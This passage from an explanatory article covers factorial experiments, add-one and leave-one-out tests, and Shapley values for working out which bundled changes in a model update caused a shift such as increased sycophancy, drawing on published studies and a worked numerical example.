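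All of these designs rely on the assumption that complicated interactions are small. This assumption is often reasonable, but Zhang and colleagues found sets of three agent updates that were unsafe only when all three were present. A developer who has narrowed the suspects to three or four components should test every combination.

For long system prompts, even a resolution V design may be too large. *Imperative Interference* (2026) tested 22 blocks of a system prompt, which allow over four million combinations and 231 pairs. It first removed each block alone, then used a covering array, a short list of configurations chosen so that every pair of blocks is missing together in at least one of them. This method can search for pairs that fail together using few configurations, but it gives less reliable estimates than a factorial experiment would, because each configuration also lacks other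 blocks and the list is not balanced to cancel out their effects.

### Five changes to a small language model

*Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) is the most relevant published example for model training. It tests five popular changes to how developers build and pretrain language models. One adds experts, small subnetworks of which only a few process each token. Another replaces the usual optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights, with Muon. A third, the hybrid change, swaps six of the eight attention layers for a different kind of layer. The last two add extra normalisation and a gate on the output of each attention layer.

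Sengupta trained 16 of the 32 combinations with two seeds each, on about 300 million tokens per run. The selection consists of the five configurations with one change, the ten with three changes and the one with all five, which makes it a resolution V design. The outcome was loss on new text, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, so negative effects are improvements. The single changes and the largest interactions, on the half scale, were:

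| Effect on loss | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | −0.0964 | −0.1001 | −0.0983 |
| Muon | −0.0486 | −0.0526 | −0.0506 |
| Hybrid | −0.0369 | −0.0361 | −0.0365 |
| Extra normalisation | −0.0190 | −0.0198 | −0.0194 |
| Gate | +0.0021 | +0.0015 | +0.0018 |
| Muon and hybrid | +0.0106 | +0.0139 | +0.0122 |
| Gate and Muon | +0.0108 | +0.0124 | +0.0116 |
| Normalisation and experts | −0.0124 | −0.0099 | −0.0111 |

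The margin of error for a mean is ±0.0043, after a correction for testing 15 effects. Four of the five main effects and six of the ten two-way interactions exceed it. The large gains are mostly additive, but the interactions are big enough to affect the choice between the smaller changes. Muon, for example, lowers the loss by about 0.063 without the hybrid layers and by 0.038 with them.

The second seed changed the conclusions. With only one seed, Sengupta had to estimate the noise from the spread of the effects, using a standard method that assumes most effects are zero. This gave a standard deviation between runs of about 0.020, and only the three largest main effects stood out. With the second seed, the estimate fell to 0.0036, and the benefit of extra normalisation and several interactions also stood out. The first method overestimated the noise because most of the effects were real,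 and it treated them as noise. It would probably do the same for a bundled update, since developers choose components they expect to have an effect.

Adding only the gate to the unmodified model lowered the loss by 0.019, about as much as extra normalisation does on average. A team that tested each change separately would therefore have adopted the gate, even though it made no detectable difference on average across the 16 combinations.

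It is less clear why the benefit disappeared. If there were no interactions among three or more changes, the estimates for the first seed would predict almost no effect on loss from the gate alone (+0.0007). The measured effect differs from this by 0.020, nearly four times the standard error estimated from the repeated runs. Unless the run with no changes was unusual, some of the interactions that the design cannot separate are probably not negligible. Sengupta also points out that the gate's near-zero average effect doesn't justify removing it from the full bundle. That decision requires a leave-one-out comparison, and the selection included no configurations with exactly four changes.

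Sengupta measured pretraining loss rather than personality, in models with about 50 million active weights, so the results provide little evidence about how strongly the parts of a post-training update interact. They may also overstate the precision that 32 runs can give, because the effect of the experts was 27 times the standard deviation between runs. U's main effect in the invented bundle is 5.4 times the assumed seed noise, and a real component might raise sycophancy by much less.

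### Separating three changes made at once

*Knowing the Store* (Mullick and Tüzün, 2026) used a factorial experiment for a problem much closer to a bundled update. It studied assistants with long-term memory, which can answer from a plan that the user has since cancelled. The researchers gave a model a summary of the stored records, without their contents, and asked it to judge whether the memory held something outdated that would make the answer wrong. In a pilot, the model showed no ability to do this. They then made three changes at once, adding information about which records were outdated to the summary, and worked examples and a separate detection step to the prompt. The model did much better, but nobody could tell which change was responsible.

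The researchers scored each configuration in the factorial experiment by the probability that the model ranks a question with an outdated record above one without, so 0.5 is chance. Adding the information about outdated records raised the score by 0.198, with a 95% interval from 0.130 to 0.264. The main effects of the two prompt changes were +0.013 and −0.019, and both intervals included zero. The configuration matching the redesigned system scored 0.734, the same as before, which rules out that something else had changed in the meantime.

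This was easier than tracing a shift in personality because none of the changes required training and one was far larger than the others. A prompt change that helps in one setting and hurts in another can have a main effect near zero, so a developer should look at the individual configurations before calling it harmless.

### A plan for an expensive update

Suppose an update has six trained changes and four new prompt lines, and each full training run is expensive. The developer can't run all 1,024 combinations, but can learn a lot from far fewer.

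The developer can start by grouping related changes and testing each group as a single change. The six trained changes might form three groups, such as new fine-tuning data, new preference data and new reward signals, which gives eight training recipes, one for each combination of groups. If a group makes no difference to sycophancy in any combination, the developer can set it aside and split up the others. Two changes in the same group could cancel out, so it is better to separate a change meant to make the model warmer from one meant to make it more critical.

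The second step is to cross the prompts with the trained checkpoints. The four prompt lines allow 16 prompts, and testing each on eight checkpoints covers 128 configurations with only eight training runs. This especially helps in estimating interactions between training and prompts, because two prompts tested on the same checkpoint share its seed noise, which mostly cancels when the developer subtracts one score from the other. The estimated effects of the trained changes still depend on only eight runs, however many prompts the developer tries, so an analysis that treats the 128 scores as independent will make those effects look far more certain than they are. In the invented bundle, the eight configurations need only four training runs, but U's main effect then has a standard error of 2 points instead of 1.4.

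The same method works partway through training. If one suspected change is in the fine-tuning data and another is a reward signal, the developer can fine-tune two checkpoints, one with the data change and one without, and then run reinforcement learning from each with and without the signal. The two reinforcement learning runs that start from the same checkpoint share the noise from its fine-tuning.

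*CAFE* (Lukassen, Weisser and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that runs every combination of a system's swappable parts and estimates their effects. The test system answered questions using one of three retrieval methods, one of three models and a final step that was either on or off, which gave 18 configurations tested on 50 questions. The final step did nothing even when on, as a check on the analysis, and the tool correctly found no effect from it. The experiment also found an interaction that testing one part at a time would have missed. On a scale from 0 to 2, the best retrieval method raised the smallest model's score by 1.23 but the largest model's by only 0.65.

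The third step is to do most of the training on smaller models or with shorter runs, and use the results to choose one or two suspect components. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) took a similar approach in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They compared individual design choices in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours, combined the best ones, and then ran leave-one-out tests of 16,000 GPU-hours each.

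The last step is to run the suspect's add-one and leave-one-out tests at full scale. The old model and the full bundle already exist, so this takes as few as two new training runs. For U, the two effects differ by 20 points. With one seed per configuration and seed noise of 2 points, the standard error of that difference is 4 points, so one run of each configuration can confirm an interaction this large but not one of 5 points.

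### Whether small-scale results carry over

Screening on small models is useful only if the large model behaves similarly. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk et al., 2026) explains why this can't be assumed. A controlled experiment on small models shows a change's effect at that scale, but no number of small runs can establish that the effect is the same at full scale. If a behaviour appears only above a certain size, smaller models can't be used to study it at all.

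The best evidence that this matters for sycophancy comes from De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*. They tested 56 open models, with 0.3 to 32 billion weights, on facts that the models knew. They used eight kinds of pressure, such as a confident user or an expert, to push the models towards a wrong answer, and scored each model by how often it gave in to the kind that worked best on it. For 23 pairs, they compared a base model with its instruction-tuned version, which has been through the developer's whole post-training process.

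Instruction tuning made the model more robust in 17 of the 23 pairs. Five of the six exceptions had 4 billion weights or fewer. Below 7 billion weights, instruction tuning had no reliable benefit, and when it did harm, the harm tended to be large. Above that size, it usually helped. A developer who screened post-training on a 1-billion-weight model could therefore be wrong about whether it raises or lowers sycophancy.

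Companies may post-train their small and large models differently, so this doesn't isolate the effect of scale. Instruction tuning is also a process rather than one component, and giving up a correct fact is different from flattering someone's business plan. Even so, a change in an effect's direction is more worrying than a change in its size, and the pattern appeared across several model families.

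Khatri and colleagues provide a cleaner example, though for accuracy in mathematics. One of their changes was more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer. In a model with 8 billion weights and a basic training recipe, this raised the estimated ceiling on performance from 0.52 to 0.61, well beyond the margin of about 0.02 they found between repeated runs. Removing it from their full recipe on the same model made little difference, but on a much larger model it helped even with the full recipe. The value of the change depended on both the other changes and the size of the model, so a leave-one-out test on the smaller model would have suggested that it was unnecessary.

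Other results are more encouraging. The same researchers fitted a curve to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run and predicted the second half closely, although some methods that looked better early fell behind later. In *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), five training settings ranked almost the same on models with 0.5 billion and 7 billion weights (a rank correlation of 0.90). But five settings is a very small sample, and some high learning rates that suited the small model caused the large one to overfit.

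Data choices can also transfer well from small models to large ones, but this depends on how the small models are trained. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 versions of a pretraining dataset on a model with 125 million weights and on a tuned model with 1 billion. At a common learning rate, the two rankings differed greatly, and for one pair of datasets, a slight change in the small model's learning rate reversed which looked better. With a much lower learning rate, the rank correlation between the small and large models rose above 0.95. The outcome was again pretraining loss. The low learning rate may not work for personality, because a model that barely changes during training may never become measurably more sycophantic.

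Before dividing up the bundle, the developer can check whether the small model trained with all of it is more sycophantic than the small version of the old model. If it isn't, the experiment has failed to reproduce the problem, and its estimates for individual components are of little use. If it is, the small experiment is a reasonable way to find components that may have caused the shift. It is much weaker evidence that a component is harmless, because a small model may be unable to show the effect. A prompt line that asks the model to match the user's tone can't do much harm to a model that is bad at following instructions. At least one full-scale run should therefore test the components that looked harmless, for example by adding all of them to the old model together.

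## Dividing a joint effect among the changes

Once a developer has tested every combination of changes, people may still want to know what share of the shift each change caused. If the changes interact, this question has no unique answer. Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, explains why with the example of two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, counting each man's bricks is a fair way to measure their contributions. But if one man only prepares mortar for the other to use, it makes no sense to compare the volumes of mortar and bricks.

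Lewontin treats choosing between alternative causes as a separate problem. That problem often has an answer, as in the earlier case where the reward signal U caused nearly all of the damage by itself. The difficulty is limited to the part of a shift that occurs only when several changes are made together.

### Splitting the shift into parts

In the invented bundle, the 27-point rise in sycophancy is the sum of the parts calculated earlier. U alone adds 3 points, the fresher data D adds 1, and the prompt line P adds 2. The joint parts are 3 points for U and D, 8 for U and P, 1 for D and P, and 9 for all three. Each part is what a set of components adds beyond the parts of its smaller subsets. Game theorists call these parts Harsanyi dividends.

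Only 6 of the 27 points come from components acting alone. The other 21 appear only when two or three components are on together, and the eight scores don't determine how to divide them. U's share could range from 3 points (its add-one effect), if it is credited with none of the joint effects, to 23 points (its leave-one-out effect), if it is fully credited with every joint effect it is involved in.

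### The Shapley value

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they divide a disease's burden among several risk factors. Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell (2020), in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, imagine removing the factors from a population one after another. The total reduction in disease doesn't depend on the order, but each factor's share does. One way to summarise a factor's contribution is to average its share over every possible order.

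The Shapley value is the same kind of average. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in the early 1950s as a way to divide a group's earnings among its members. There are six orders in which a developer could add U, D and P. U adds 3 points in the two orders where it comes first, 6 when it comes just after D, 11 when it comes just after P, and 23 in the two orders where it comes last. Its Shapley value is therefore:

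(3 + 3 + 6 + 11 + 23 + 23)/6 = 11.5 points

For k components, the general formula for component i is:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (k − |S| − 1)! / k!] × [y(S with i) − y(S)]

The sum covers every set S of the other components, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of components in S. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the components in S come before i.

The Shapley value is the only division adding up to the total effect that satisfies three axioms, which Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) list in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. Symmetry requires that two components get equal shares if they always add the same amount. The dummy axiom gives nothing to a component that never makes a difference. Additivity requires that if one metric is the sum of two others, a component's share of the first is the sum of its shares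 of the other two. Other divisions of the total can satisfy any two of these axioms.

The axioms lead to a simpler calculation. Additivity lets the developer divide each part of the shift separately and add up the results. D plays no role in the 8 points that need both U and P, so it gets none of them. U and P are interchangeable there, because the 8 points disappear without either one, so each gets 4. The whole calculation is:

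| Part of the shift | Points | U | D | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| P | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| U and D | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| U and P | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| D and P | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| U, D and P | 9 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 11.5 | 6 | 9.5 |

The main effects from the factorial experiment are slightly smaller than the Shapley values and add up to only 24.75 points, because each includes a quarter of the three-way part instead of a third. Both measures include half of each two-way part.

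### What the shares assume

Removing U lowers sycophancy by 23 points, from 30% to 7%. That is more than U's Shapley value of 11.5 points because removing U also eliminates the portions of its joint parts assigned to D and P.

*Feature Importance* (2023) criticises the use of Shapley values in statistics. It asks what a value of 7.2 would mean and why anyone should expect the importance of interacting variables to add up. U's 11.5 points have an exact meaning, which is the average increase from adding U when the changes are added in a random order. But companies don't choose the order at random, so this average rarely corresponds to a decision anyone has to make.

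Some orders may also make more sense than others. Kumar and colleagues discuss a proposal to average only over orders that place causes before their effects. A developer might allow only orders in which training comes before the prompt. P would then always come last in the order and get 20 points, while U would get 4.5 and D 2.5. P would overtake U even though all eight scores stayed the same.

The shares also depend on how the developer counts the components. Kumar and colleagues show that counting an exact duplicate of one variable as a separate variable changes the other variables' shares. Suppose the system prompt contains line P twice, and one copy works as well as two. Counting the copies as separate components cuts P's combined share from 9.5 points to 6.5 and raises U's from 11.5 to 13.6, even though the assistant's behavior hasn't changed. The same problem arises if a developer splits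 a dataset into batches that teach the same habit.

Even if everyone agrees on the components and the orders, noise can leave the ranking uncertain. With one run per configuration and seed noise of 2 points, the gap between U and P is 2 points with a standard error of 2 points. The choice of scale also affects the shares, though not much in this bundle, where U gets 43% of the shift in percentage points and 46% in log-odds.

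### Five parts of an AI agent

In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested every combination of five parts of an AI agent: tool use, memory, planning, structured reasoning and reflection. Each was a block of text in the system prompt, so the experiment needed no training. The planning block, for example, told the model to plan its search for information before each action.

Liu ran all 32 combinations with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 100 questions from each of two benchmarks. HotpotQA asks questions that require several facts, and its score, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the model's answer overlaps with the correct one. GSM8K consists of school maths problems, and its score is the share answered correctly. The Shapley values were:

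| Component | HotpotQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | +0.177 | +0.194 |
| Structured reasoning | +0.028 | +0.023 |
| Reflection | +0.004 | +0.065 |
| Memory | −0.016 | +0.015 |
| Planning | −0.029 | −0.057 |

Reflection contributed almost nothing on HotpotQA but was the second most useful component on GSM8K. Planning hurt performance on both. The values for tool use are hard to interpret because the block that enabled tools also contained the instructions for submitting an answer, so switching it off removed both. No configuration without that block scored above 0.1 on HotpotQA.

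A Shapley value can be a misleading guide to how much removing a component would help. Planning's Shapley value on GSM8K was −0.057, but removing planning from the full agent raised accuracy from 0.24 to 0.42, a gain about three times as large.

Liu's main finding is that the full agent did worse than a simpler one. Over ten seeds on HotpotQA, the agent with only tool use averaged 0.233 and the full agent averaged 0.177, which is 24% lower. Liu reports the gap as 32%, measured relative to the lower score. Liu defines cross-component interference as any case in which adding a component lowers the score. This definition doesn't require an interaction, because it includes a component that lowers the score whichever other components are present.

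To test whether interactions mattered, Liu fitted two statistical models to the 32 HotpotQA scores and checked how well each predicted the score of a configuration left out of the fit. The model with one effect per component explained 87% of the variation. Adding every pairwise interaction reduced this to 75%, because the larger model had too many terms for so few scores. Liu concludes that the interference was mostly additive, meaning much of the harm came from components that were harmful on average.

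That may be right, but the fit is weaker evidence than it seems, because tool use alone accounts for about 86% of the variation in the 32 scores. Among the 16 configurations that include tool use, the separate effects of the other four components explain only about 37% of the variation. The rest could be interactions or noise, since these 16 scores, each from a single run, differ about as much as repeated runs of one configuration did.

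The ten-seed averages provide a better test. Adding one component to the tool-use agent lowered its score by 0.006 for memory, 0.011 for planning, 0.018 for structured reasoning and 0.040 for reflection. These losses total 0.075, more than the full agent's loss of 0.056. The separate losses are therefore enough to explain the full agent's loss, although the estimates are too noisy to rule out interactions. Reflection also looks like the most harmful addition in these averages, but its Shapley value, which averages over many other settings and comes from a single run, is slightly positive.

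The harm may also depend on the model. In Liu's one-seed test with Claude Haiku 4.5, the tool-use agent scored 0.396 and the full agent 0.398. A Shapley value measured on one model and task may be a poor estimate for another.

### Interactions that change during training

Shapley values can also change as training continues. Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, divided arithmetic problems into eight sets, two for each number of operators from two to five. They trained models on all 256 combinations of the sets, using three seeds, and measured accuracy every two passes through the data.

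Around the time the models learned to solve five-operator problems, having both sets of such problems helped more than the sum of their separate effects. By the end of training, having both added about 20 percentage points less than that sum (17 to 22 across seeds). Perhaps the models needed both sets to learn the method quickly but could learn it from either one given enough time.

The separate contributions also changed during training. Problems with three and four operators helped the models solve five-operator problems early on, but the five-operator sets mattered most later. Separate effects left up to about 66% of the variation unexplained during training and about 22% at the end. A developer who divides up a shift after a short training run may therefore get quite different shares from those for the finished model.

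Sets of changes with the same total share can also produce very different outcomes. Heidari and colleagues describe four datasets, numbered 1 to 4, and a model that succeeds only if it trains on 1 or 2 and also on 3 or 4. Each dataset has a Shapley value of one quarter, so the shares of any two add up to one half. But a model trained on 1 and 3 succeeds, while one trained on 1 and 2 fails.

### Matching the number to the decision

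In *Agents That Matter*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether it helps to match the measure to the planned change. They wanted to choose the agents in teams of AI agents whose prompts were most worth improving. One method ranked agents by their Shapley values for removal from the team. The alternatives measured the effect of giving an agent an improved prompt, which was the change the researchers planned to make.

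Improving only the top-ranked agent's prompt led the teams to complete 44.2% of tasks when the ranking came from the removal method, 48.0% when it came from testing the improved prompts one agent at a time, and 49.1% when it came from Shapley values for the improved prompts. Measuring the effect of improving prompts instead of removing agents therefore mattered more than averaging over combinations. Testing one agent at a time also used 79% fewer tokens than the matching Shapley calculation. Lu and colleagues found much less agreement between leave-one-out and Shapley rankings on a benchmark where two agents had the same role, because removing either one made little difference.

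For a bundled update, the developer can choose the number in the same way:

| Decision | Number to report | Result for U |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to approve one change to the old model | Add-one effect | 3 points |
| Which change to withdraw from the release | Leave-one-out effect | 23 points |
| How to summarise each change's part in the whole shift | Shapley value | 11.5 points |

The developer should also state the margin of error, the scale, the list of components and what "off" meant for each one.

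An exact Shapley value requires a score for every configuration, which means 1,024 scores for ten components. Ferguson and colleagues approximate the average by sampling orders at random and recommend at least 1,000 of them. Sampling is practical with a fitted statistical model, but each new configuration of a model update may need its own training run. In that case, it is better to report the add-one and leave-one-out effects, which take only 22 configurations, and leave the joint effect undivided.

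If the full table exists, the developer should publish it so that readers can calculate all three numbers and check decisions that those numbers don't cover, such as withdrawing two of five bundled changes. Lewontin similarly argues that the real object of study in genetics is the table of outcomes for each combination of genes and environment.
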